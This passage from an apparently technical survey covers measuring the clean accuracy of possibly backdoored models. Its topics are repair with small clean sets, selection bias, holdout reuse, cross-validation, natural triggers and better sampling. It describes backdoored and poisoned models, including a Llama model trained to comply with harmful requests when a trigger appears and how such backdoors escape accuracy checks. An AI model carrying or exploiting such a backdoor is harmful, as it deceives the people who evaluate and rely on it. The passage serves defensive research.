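*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that also uses one small clean set throughout. For each class, the method computes the smallest change to the model's internal activity that would push every image in the set into that class. It treats a class with an unusually small change as the attacker's target, then fine-tunes the model to classify the same images correctly with and without that change. Because the model is fine-tuned to classify these images correctly, its accuracy on them can't be evidence that the fine-tuning did no harm.

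Choosing the setting that scores highest on the evaluation images can inflate its score, even if no model has trained on those images, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

### Repair with 5,000, 500 and 50 images

Papers on repair usually don't report accuracy on the repair images, so measurements of how much it differs from test accuracy are hard to find. Wu and Wang's 2021 results allow a rough inference.

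They trained backdoored models on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took the repair images from the other 10%, so the repair images were unseen data, although Wei and colleagues classified them otherwise. The table shows averages over six attacks. Before repair, the average clean accuracy was 94.0% and the attack success rate 97.6%. Mode connectivity repair searches for a path of low-error weights between two backdoored models and uses a model from that path.

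| Repair method | Clean accuracy with 5,000 / 500 / 50 images (%) | Attack success with 5,000 / 500 / 50 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 93.5 / 92.5 / 87.5 | 1.9 / 1.2 / 2.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.7 / 92.0 / 90.4 | 2.2 / 21.3 / 34.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 87.1 / 90.5 / 88.9 | 2.1 / 12.4 / 43.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 85.3 / 87.0 / 79.5 | 1.7 / 3.0 / 24.2 |
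| Mode connectivity repair | 88.3 / 86.3 / 81.1 | 8.8 / 16.3 / 32.8 |

Wu and Wang's pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points with 5,000 images, 1.5 with 500 and 6.5 with 50. With 50 images, one attack still succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, though the rate varied a lot between runs.

Strangely, plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning kept more clean accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000. Wu and Wang conjecture that a model overfits 500 images easily and so keeps more of its original accuracy. Probably, once the model gets all 500 right, little error is left to correct, so further training hardly changes the weights and the model stays close to the original, including its backdoor. The attack success rates fit this explanation. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time with 500 images but only 2.1% with 5,000.

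Every figure in the table comes from test images that weren't used in the repair, so the models repaired with 500 images were more accurate on new images than those repaired with 5,000. This doesn't mean that a defender can measure accuracy better with 500 images, or that a model's score on the repair images is close to its true accuracy.

If Wu and Wang's conjecture is right, the model's score on the repair images is far above its true clean accuracy. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, or roughly 500 passes through a set of 500 images, so the model probably learned to classify nearly all of them correctly. At the lower learning rate, its score on those images would have been about 9 points above its test accuracy of 90.5%. With 50 images and the higher learning rate, the gap would have been about 20 points on average. For one attack, test accuracy fell to 60.5%, so the gap could have been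 nearly 40 points.

The effect of more data also depends on how a method uses it. Xu, Xu and Zhu fine-tuned models without a backdoor on between 1% and 100% of the clean training data, for a fixed number of passes over the data. The loss of accuracy rose from 0.28 points at 1% to 1.06 points at 10%, then disappeared at 100%. They attribute the rise to the extra training steps that come with more images. Wu and Wang always fine-tuned for the same number of steps, so extra steps can't explain their result.

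### The best of 20 settings

Suppose the defender repairs the model in 20 ways, with different learning rates and pruning rates, and tests every version on the same 500 images, which weren't used for repair. Each score is an unbiased estimate of that version's accuracy. But if all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 93%, the highest score will, on average, be above 93%.

Write each score as 93% plus the standard error times *Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable (one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If the errors are independent, the largest of the 20 values is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(*x*)²⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that one value is below *x*. Differentiating gives the density of the largest value, and its average is

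∫ *x* × 20 × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)¹⁹ d*x* = 1.87

where φ is the standard normal density. With 500 images the standard error is 1.14 points, so the best score is about 2.1 points too high on average. The defender picks a model that is no better than the other 19 and measures its accuracy at about 95%.

But the errors aren't independent, because all 20 versions face the same images and descend from the same model. An easy set raises every score, which doesn't affect which one comes out on top. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, only the part of the error that they don't share contributes to the selection effect:

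bias = *c*<sub>k</sub> × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Here *c*<sub>k</sub> is the average of the largest of *k* independent standard normal values, such as 1.87 for *k* = 20. The defender can find ρ by counting. Let *D* be the share of images that exactly one of two versions gets right. For two equally accurate versions, *D* is the variance of the difference between their scores on one image, which also equals 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). Substituting this into the formula removes both *p* and ρ:

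bias = *c*<sub>k</sub> × √(*D* / 2*n*)

In the running example, the original and repaired models differed on 5.2% of images. If the 20 versions differ from each other on the same share of images, ρ is 0.6 and the bias falls from 2.1 to 1.3 points. If they differ on only 2%, the bias falls to 0.8 points.

| Settings tried | *c*<sub>k</sub> | 500 images, independent errors | 500 images, *D* = 5.2% | 10,000 images, *D* = 5.2% |
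|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The last three columns give the bias in percentage points. The bias grows slowly with the number of settings, so trying 100 instead of 20 adds less than a point. It depends more on the number of images. With 50 images and independent errors, the best of 20 models that each have 93% accuracy scores 98.7% on average, and there is a 42% chance that at least one gets every image right.

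Choosing by score is still worthwhile if the settings differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are independent. The version with the highest score is then on average 1.2 points more accurate than the typical version. Its score is on average 2.8 points higher, so the defender overestimates the improvement by 1.6 points.

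A fixed minimum accuracy doesn't prevent the problem. Under the service-level agreement that requires 92%, a model with a true accuracy of 91% passes a test on 500 images about 24% of the time. If a defender tries ten repairs that all leave the model at 91%, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. Shared errors lower this chance, but it is still much higher than 24%.

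### Choosing a pruning threshold without the trigger

Researchers can choose settings using information that a defender doesn't have. BackdoorBench runs Wu and Wang's pruning with many thresholds. Among those that keep clean accuracy within 10% of its original value, or about 9 points, it picks the one with the lowest attack success rate on triggered test images.

Xu, Xu and Zhu reanalyzed the saved results with a rule that uses only clean accuracy and picks the most pruning that stays within the same limit. The average loss of clean accuracy rose from 2.49 points to 6.44 (95% interval 5.1 to 7.8) for the never-poisoned twins of the BadNets models, and from 1.78 to 6.79 for the WaNet twins. Xu, Xu and Zhu had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point on BadNets, and they report that this prediction failed.

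The difference arises because a twin has no backdoor to find. Its attack success rate is already below 1%, and small changes between thresholds are mostly noise. BackdoorBench's rule picks the threshold with the lowest attack success rate, often one that prunes almost nothing. The loss for individual BadNets twins ranged from 0 to 8.8 points. The rule based on clean accuracy prunes up to the limit whether or not there is a backdoor. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on backdoored models, where the attack success rate is informative, compared with 35 of 110 on the twins.

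The 6.44-point loss is therefore a better guide for a defender who repairs a model as a precaution and follows such a rule. It is a real loss of accuracy on new images, not a measurement error. A stricter limit would reduce the loss but could leave a backdoor in place.

Xu, Xu and Zhu tried a stricter limit on models they had trained themselves. They chose the pruning threshold using the defender's 2,500 images, allowing accuracy on those images to drop by at most 2 points. Accuracy on the test set dropped by 2.00 points on average, and the pruning removed the backdoor in only 3 of 14 models. Unless every model landed exactly on the limit, the defender's images must have understated the average loss, though probably only slightly. They were a poor test because they had been used to train the models, to learn which neurons to prune and to choose the threshold.

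### Asking the same holdout set many questions

The formula for the best of 20 settings assumes that the defender fixes all 20 in advance, in which case the bias grows roughly with √(ln *k* / *n*). In practice, people look at the first few scores before deciding what to try next, which can make the bias grow much faster. Someone who combines many small changes, each kept because it raised the score by luck, can push the bias up roughly in proportion to √(*k* / *n*).

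*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to answer such a sequence of questions. The analyst has a training set and a separate holdout set but can't see the holdout scores directly. For each model, a program compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold (with random noise added), it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout set.

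The noise hides the effect of any single example, so the analyst can't gradually tune a model to the holdout set. In one demonstration, Dwork and colleagues used random labels, which no classifier can predict with more than 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst who selected features using an ordinary holdout set got a score well above 50%, while the reusable holdout kept the score close to 50%.

They had 10,000 holdout examples, and the method works poorly with a few hundred. To keep *k* answers within *t* of the truth with 95% probability, the guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to

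ln(*k* / 0.05) / *t*²

multiplied by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the budget. For 20 settings and a tolerance of 2 points, the expression alone comes to about 15,000, before that factor and a constant.

The noise makes the holdout less precise even without a formal guarantee. Suppose the defender repairs the model with 250 images and keeps 250 as a holdout. At 93% accuracy, noise with a standard deviation of 1 point makes an answer from the holdout about as precise as one from 181 images without noise. A fine-tuned model would also use up the budget at once, because it scores nearly 100% on its repair images and perhaps 89% on the holdout. The two scores always differ, so every answer counts against the budget.

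Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence that heavy reuse of large public test sets leads to overfitting. They examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Competitors could submit many models and see each one's score on a public holdout set, but the organisers decided the final ranking with a separate set used only once. If competitors had overfitted the public set, their scores should have dropped on the final one.

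Reusing a defender's private set may distort scores more than reusing a Kaggle test set, mainly because the private set is much smaller. If the models differ on 5.2% of images, picking the best of 1,000 settings overstates accuracy by about half a point with 10,000 images and by 2.3 points with 500. Kaggle competitors also can't train on the holdout labels, whereas a defender short of clean images is tempted to use all of them for repair. The Kaggle results are good evidence that reading scores off a large test set does limited harm, but they don't cover fine-tuning a model on 500 images and then testing it on the same ones.

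### Dividing 500 images between repair and evaluation

The simplest way to avoid reuse is to split the images once, repair with one part and evaluate with the other. Repairing with fewer images may damage the model more.

Xu, Xu and Zhu measured how the damage from fine-pruning depends on the amount of clean data. They pruned 30% of the channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern) in CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor, then fine-tuned the models on different shares of the 50,000 training images.

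| Clean data | Images | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.19 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 |

Backdoored models lost almost the same amount, 3.80 points with 1% of the data and nothing with 100%. Wu and Wang found the opposite trend for fine-pruning, where 500 images preserved more accuracy than 5,000. They pruned only the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned for a fixed number of steps, so their figures may not apply to other versions of the method.

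The loss rises by about 0.6 points when the number of images halves from 1,000 to 500. There are no measurements below 500. If the trend continues, a defender with 500 images and a model that starts at 93% faces roughly these choices:

| Repair images | Evaluation images | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Standard error of the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 3.8 | no fair score |
| 400 | 100 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
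| 250 | 250 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

An even split looks reasonable here. Compared with using every image for repair, it lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points and gives the defender a score with a 95% margin of about 4 points. Moving another 150 images to evaluation lowers accuracy by another 0.8 points and reduces the standard error by only 0.4 points. The case for an even split is weaker if the repair needs the images to remove the backdoor at all. In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 21% with 500 images and 34% with 50, and a defender can't see that increase.

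A defender with plenty of clean data can set some aside for evaluation with little effect on the repaired model. Setting aside 5,000 of 50,000 clean images would probably lower its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

A defender who also wants to choose between settings could divide the 250 evaluation images again, using 125 to choose and 125 for the final score. This removes the upward bias from selection but gives a standard error of 2.3 points at 93% accuracy. If there are 20 equally good versions that differ on only 2% of images, choosing and scoring on all 250 gives a smaller typical error of 1.9 points, even though the score is about 1.2 points too high on average. If the versions differ on 10% of images, that typical error rises to about 2.9 points and dividing is better. Dividing is also safer when the defender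 has to show that the model meets a minimum accuracy, because choosing and scoring on the same images inflates the score.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets the defender use every image for both repair and evaluation without testing any model on images used to repair it. The defender splits the 500 images into five groups of 100, repairs a fresh copy of the original model on four of the groups and tests it on the fifth. Doing this five times, with a different group left out each time, gives one test result for each of the 500 images. The defender then repairs the original model once more with all 500 images and keeps that version.

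At an accuracy of about 89%, the standard error of the combined score is roughly 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 for a single split into 400 repair images and 100 evaluation images. The five models had only 400 repair images each, so the trend above implies they are about 0.2 points less accurate than the final model. This makes the estimate slightly too low, which is safer than too high.

The main weakness of cross-validation is that the defender never tests the model they keep. The cross-validated score estimates how well the repair procedure works on average, so it predicts the final model's accuracy well only if repairs with different images give similar results. When Wu and Wang's pruning used 500 images, the repaired models' accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 points between runs, so the average would be close to the final model's accuracy. With fine-tuning on 50 images,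 the standard deviation was as high as 9.4 points, which makes the average a poor estimate of any one model's accuracy.

Repair can vary this much with larger sets too. Xu, Xu and Zhu applied Zhang and colleagues' Fine-mixing to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, with three different draws of 2,000 clean examples. All three repairs removed the backdoor. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose by 0.45 and 0.7 points in two cases and fell by 8.6 in the other. All the models answered the same 2,000 questions, and each score had a standard error of about 1 point, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain the difference. A defender who cross-validated this procedure could get four good results and still end up with a final model that lost 8 points. With a fixed split, the defender tests the same model they will use and would probably notice the loss.

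Cross-validation also takes longer. Wu and Wang report about 4 minutes for their pruning and 24 minutes for fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, so five test repairs and a final one would take about 24 minutes with their pruning and 2.4 hours with fine-pruning. If the defender uses cross-validation to choose between 20 settings, the chosen setting's score is again too high. Nested cross-validation corrects this by repeating the whole selection in each of the five rounds, using only the images available for repair in that round. With five inner groups, comparing the settings takes 500 repairs, or about 34 hours for Wu and Wang's pruning.

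A less demanding alternative is to choose the settings without using the suspect model or the evaluation images. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the repair against a known attack, such as BadNets, and using the same settings for the unknown one. In their experiments, the BadNets settings also worked for the other attacks on the same network, and pruning thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four network designs tested. One of the four, MobileNet-V2, needed a different value for another setting, so the defender should tune on the same design as the suspect model.

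## Whether a backdoor makes the estimate less reliable

A backdoor can lower a model's true clean accuracy, but it doesn't make an estimate of that accuracy from a random sample less reliable. If a backdoored model and an honestly trained one are both right on 93% of trigger-free inputs, 500 new images drawn at random from those inputs estimate both accuracies equally well. The larger problem is that clean accuracy covers only inputs without the trigger, however precisely the defender measures it.

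### Why the usual error formulas still apply

A classifier with fixed weights is either right or wrong on any given input. An attacker may have influenced which inputs it gets wrong, but the defender draws the evaluation images at random, so each image has probability *p*, the model's true accuracy, of being classified correctly. The usual formulas use nothing else about the model, so they apply equally to a backdoored one. If the backdoor reduces the true accuracy from 93% to 91%, the standard error on 500 images rises from 1.14 to 1.28 percentage points, the same as for any other model with 91% accuracy.

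Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a small held-out set from the distribution it will be used on, so the company will find it hard to lie about the classifier's accuracy. They add that such spot checks miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs.

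The argument depends on three conditions. The model must be fixed before the defender draws the images, which rules out images the defender has used for repair. The model's maker must not know which images the defender will use. Finally, the images must be a random draw from the intended distribution, since a biased source distorts any model's score.

The maker may know everything else, including where the images will come from, how many there will be and the passing score. The formulas hold for every model the maker could send, so the maker can improve a model's chance of passing only by raising its true accuracy.

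### Public test sets

The CIFAR-10 test set doesn't meet the second condition. Anyone can download its images and labels, so the maker could have seen them before fixing the model. The 95% in a confidence interval is a probability over random draws of images made after the model is fixed. With a public set, the images came first, and the model may depend on them.

Choosing 500 of the 10,000 public images at random doesn't solve this, because the model's score on them estimates its accuracy on the public set, which may be far higher than its accuracy on new inputs.

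If the model's maker never used the public test images, the model's score on them is very good evidence of its clean accuracy, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. But the defender has to trust the maker about that. A private random set of 500 images has a margin of 2.2 points regardless of who made the model, so it can be better evidence than a public set 20 times its size.

A low public score is still a reason to reject a model, because having seen the images would normally raise the score. A public score several points above the private one is suspicious but doesn't prove cheating, because ordinary models also scored lower on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one.

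### What an accurate figure leaves out

Clean accuracy excludes triggered inputs by definition, so even a perfect measurement of it is no evidence that a backdoor is absent. In their paper on *SAGE*, a method for removing poisoned training data, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) say this is why a backdoored model looks normal when someone monitors its overall accuracy.

Suppose a defender believes that 5% of the models in a repository have backdoors, and that these models are as accurate on clean inputs as the rest. After a model scores 94.2%, the defender should still put the chance of a backdoor at 5%, because that score is equally likely with or without a backdoor.

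More sophisticated testing has limits too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors exist which no efficient test can detect.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a related kind of protection is impossible for many common attacks. If the rule that defines the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Training on those examples taught the attacker's model the rule, so the defender can repeat the training and get a model that recognizes triggers. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs to do this, and a clean evaluation set has none. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

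### Triggers that occur naturally

The definition of clean accuracy assumes that someone who knows the trigger can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. This is easy if the trigger is a yellow square that an attacker adds, but some triggers are ordinary features of the world.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) calls a backdoor "semantic" if it works on unaltered inputs. Its examples from CIFAR-10 are green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). The backdoored model labels these cars as birds, and its accuracy on the main task hardly changes.

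When green cars are the trigger, an unaltered photograph of one is clean if "clean" means that nobody has tampered with it, but not if "clean" means free of the trigger. The choice of definition changes the score by at most about 0.05 percentage points, because 30 of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 show green cars.

The choice between measuring accuracy on trigger-free inputs and on all unaltered inputs matters more when the trigger is a common feature. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses black sunglasses as a trigger. Suppose 5% of the photographs a face classifier receives show people in such sunglasses, and the model classifies 2% of those and 93% of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 93% on trigger-free photographs but 88.5% on all unaltered ones.

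Researchers can choose the stricter definition because they know the trigger. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) used the striped-background trigger and removed the cars with that background from the test set. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't remove such images. If the defender's data source contains green cars, a random evaluation set will contain them at the same rate, and the score will estimate accuracy on unaltered inputs. The defender probably wants to know that accuracy, but it may be lower than the clean accuracy reported in a research paper on the same model.

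Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they used hats as the trigger for a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier. They added hats to training images of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model toward "cat".

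Some models behave this way without any attack. Khaddaj and colleagues describe how a small tennis ball in a picture can lead ImageNet classifiers to answer "tennis ball", and cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a pattern that made a normally trained model classify every cat in the sample as a bird. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) finds that public image collections contain everyday objects that could serve as triggers. High clean accuracy therefore doesn't rule out consistent failure on images with some feature, even if the defender fully trusts the model's maker.

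### Accuracy when some inputs carry the trigger

Let *s* be the share of inputs in use that carry the trigger. The accuracy that users experience is then

deployed accuracy = (1 − *s*) × clean accuracy + *s* × accuracy on triggered inputs

If 1% of inputs carry the trigger, and the model is right on 93% of clean inputs and 2% of triggered ones, the deployed accuracy is

0.99 × 93% + 0.01 × 2% = 92.1%

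The backdoor works nearly every time, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on 500 images. If *s* is 10%, deployed accuracy falls to 83.9%.

A random sample of unaltered inputs can be used to estimate *s* for a natural trigger, because the trigger already occurs in such inputs. With an artificial trigger, *s* is zero until the attacker starts using it, so no sample collected beforehand can be used to estimate its later value.

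Deployed accuracy also counts every error equally. When 10 of 10,000 inputs carry the trigger, the model makes about 699 errors on clean inputs and 9.8 on triggered ones. If an attacker-chosen error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 9.8 errors do more harm than the other 699, although they lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

### The chance of missing a rare kind of input

A random evaluation set may contain no example of an input that occurs naturally but rarely. If a kind of input makes up a share *s* of the source, each image has probability 1 − *s* of being something else, and the chance that all *n* independent images are something else is

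(1 − *s*)<sup>n</sup>

| Share of inputs | 100 images | 500 images | 2,500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

A defender with 500 images will probably see no example of something that occurs once in a thousand inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the defender needs about 3/*s* images, where *s* is the fraction of inputs in which it occurs. In this case, that is 3,000 images.

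A single example seldom reveals a problem, because the running-case model gets about 35 of 500 images wrong anyway and a green car labelled as a bird looks like one more mistake. If the model were right on 93% of green cars, measuring its accuracy on them to within about 10 percentage points would take around 25 green-car images. A random sample would need about 25,000 images to include that many if one image in a thousand showed a green car.

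### When accuracy falls for one group

Experiments on models poisoned without a trigger show that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on a small group of inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy on one group without affecting the rest. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of similar examples and measured accuracy inside and outside the attacked group.

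The table gives the average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five groups that lost the most. UTKFace contains face photographs that the model sorts by gender, IMDB contains film reviews that it classifies as positive or negative, and UCI Adult contains census records from which it predicts income.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | Fall inside the group | Fall outside the group |
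|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large model | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small model | 80.3% | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| UTKFace, large model | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, large model | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 |

Chance probably inflates these falls somewhat, because the groups were selected as the worst hit. But the ten worst-hit groups for the large CIFAR-10 model lost 51.8 points on average, far too much for chance alone to explain.

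The last column leaves out the group itself, so it isn't the fall in overall accuracy. The sizes that Jagielski and colleagues report suggest that each of the five groups in the first row made up about 0.7% of the images. Overall accuracy therefore fell by roughly

0.007 × 61.6 + 0.993 × 1.3 = 1.7 points

and less than half a point of this came from the group. A random set of 500 images would include only three or four from the group, and the attack would add about two errors on them to the 70 or so that the model makes anyway.

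The defender may also have a particular reason to care about a group. In one experiment on the census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might expose such attacks, but whoever builds it needs to know which groups to check.

Later work defines the problem the same way. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that groups in the census data vary widely in vulnerability, even to stronger attacks. *Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise describes an attacker who wants low accuracy on one group and no change elsewhere. A defender therefore can't infer accuracy on other groups from accuracy on a few convenient ones.

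### Inputs that resemble the trigger

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that slight variations of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. It calls trigger-free inputs "side-effect inputs" if the backdoored model's output on them differs from a benign model's. Errors on side-effect inputs lower clean accuracy, but if such inputs are rare, the effect is too small to measure.

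Some recent studies of language models therefore report these inputs separately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models to switch from English to German when a trigger phrase appears. It measured "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model stays in English when the input contains a phrase similar to the trigger. In one experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. Further training on clean text quickly restored it.

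They also fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. One such model had 100% clean accuracy and 93% near-trigger accuracy, so it wrongly complied with about 7% of the harmful requests that contained a near-trigger phrase. If such phrases appeared in one in 10,000 requests, these failures would lower overall clean accuracy by 0.0007 percentage points. No ordinary evaluation set could detect a drop that small, but a test made up entirely of near-trigger inputs easily detects the failures.

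In these experiments, Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" more narrowly than other papers do, to mean the share of outputs on trigger-free prompts that don't show the backdoor behaviour, whether or not the model does its task well. The Llama model with 100% clean accuracy scored 75% on 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a science test, compared with 95% for the original model. A model fine-tuned without poisoned examples scored only 50%, so the backdoor probably didn't cause the loss. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the fine-tuned models having trouble answering with a letter.

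Not every study makes this separation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes its models by a clean accuracy of about 88% and an attack success rate near 100%, neither of which measures how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) counts how often a backdoor activates by accident on 5,000 ordinary queries. Backdoors with one-word triggers did so on 0.8% to 1.2% of queries, depending on the model, and those with two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. The backdoored models scored less than 1% below the original models on a general benchmark, so the benchmark gave little sign of these activations.

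A defender could sometimes observe such an accident. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in 500 random queries is 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or 22%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 61%. But the defender would have to inspect what the model did on each query, because an accuracy score would count the accident as an ordinary error, or as a correct answer if the final answer was right.

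## Getting a better estimate from the same number of examples

A defender who can't get more than 500 labelled images may still be able to reduce the standard error by using other information, such as how common each class is, thousands of unlabelled images, or a second model's answers to compare with the suspect model's. Most of the methods below were developed because labels are expensive, and they don't depend on how the model was trained.

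### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the defender divides the inputs into groups, or strata, and draws a fixed number of random images from each. The estimate is the same weighted average that corrects for a wrong class mix:

estimate = Σ *w*<sub>h</sub> × (*k*<sub>h</sub> / *n*<sub>h</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>h</sub> is the share of inputs in stratum *h*, and the model gets *k*<sub>h</sub> of the *n*<sub>h</sub> images from that stratum right. The draws are independent, so the variances add up:

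variance = Σ *w*<sub>h</sub>² × *p*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>) / *n*<sub>h</sub>

where *p*<sub>h</sub> is the model's true accuracy in the stratum.

Take the traffic-sign model again, which is right on 97% of common signs and 70% of rare ones. Common signs make up 90% of the inputs, so its overall accuracy is 94.3%. The defender can divide 500 images between the two classes in several ways:

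| Method | Common signs | Rare signs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | about 450 | about 50 | 1.04 |
| Equal numbers | 250 | 250 | 1.01 |
| Proportional to class size | 450 | 50 | 0.97 |
| Optimal | 385 | 115 | 0.89 |

Proportional allocation beats a simple random draw because the number of rare signs no longer varies by chance. Optimal allocation also takes into account that the model's result on a rare sign is harder to predict. Moving one more image into a stratum lowers the variance by about *w*<sub>h</sub>² × *p*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>) / *n*<sub>h</sub>². At the optimum this gain is the same in every stratum, which gives the rule known as Neyman allocation:

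*n*<sub>h</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>h</sub> × √(*p*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>))

With this rule, 500 images are worth about 676 from a simple random draw.

To use this rule, the defender has to guess the class accuracies before the test. A wrong guess doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make it less precise. If the model's maker claims 99% accuracy on rare signs and the defender believes it, the rule allots only 30 images to those signs. The standard error is then 1.10 points, slightly worse than without stratification. A defender without a trustworthy guess should use proportional allocation, which can't do worse than a simple random draw.

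Stratifying by class helps only a little on a dataset like CIFAR-10. If the model is right on 97% of the images in half the classes and 89% in the other half, 500 images sampled with proportional allocation estimate its accuracy as precisely as 513 drawn at random, and 500 sampled with optimal allocation do so as precisely as 557.

Stratifying images by difficulty can give a better estimate than stratifying them by class. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller language model to sort test questions by difficulty. The smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata according to how much the answers vary. The number of questions drawn from each stratum follows an approximate version of Neyman's rule.

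They drew thousands of small samples from each benchmark and compared the estimates with the score on the full benchmark. On one benchmark, the method needed 144 questions to match the precision of 200 random ones. Across the four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer questions, with an average reduction of 22.9%. In one comparison, the strata and the allocation rule each contributed about half of the gain. Proportional allocation lowered the mean squared error by 8.6%, their rule by 16.3%, and a rule that used the true accuracies by 17.2%.

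### Active testing

Suppose the defender has 5,000 unlabelled clean images but can pay an expert to label only 500. In active testing, the defender chooses images the model is likely to get wrong, then reweights the results because those images are harder than average.

In the running case, the model gets 360 of the 5,000 pool images wrong. Suppose a second model picks out 1,000 images as doubtful, and these contain 300 of the errors. If the defender is four times as likely to draw a doubtful image as any other, half the draws will be doubtful images. The unweighted score would average 84.3% instead of 92.8%. To correct it, the defender divides each error by *N* × *q*, where *q* is the probability of drawing that image. An error on a doubtful image then counts as 0.4 errors and an error on any other image as 1.6, and the average is again 92.8%.

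The next table shows what happens as the defender concentrates more on doubtful images, assuming they can draw the same image more than once.

| How much likelier a doubtful image is | Average score before reweighting | Standard error after reweighting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 92.8% | 1.16 |
| 4 times | 84.3% | 0.87 |
| 100 times | 71.1% | 2.27 |

If doubtful images are sampled at four times the rate of the others, 500 labels give about as precise an estimate as 880 random ones. At 100 times the rate, the estimate is worse than with random sampling, because a single error on an image outside the doubtful group lowers the estimated accuracy by 4.2 points. About three times in four, the defender finds no such error and gets an estimate near 94%, which is too high.

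Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed the method for draws without repeats, using correction weights from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). The weight of the *j*-th image drawn is

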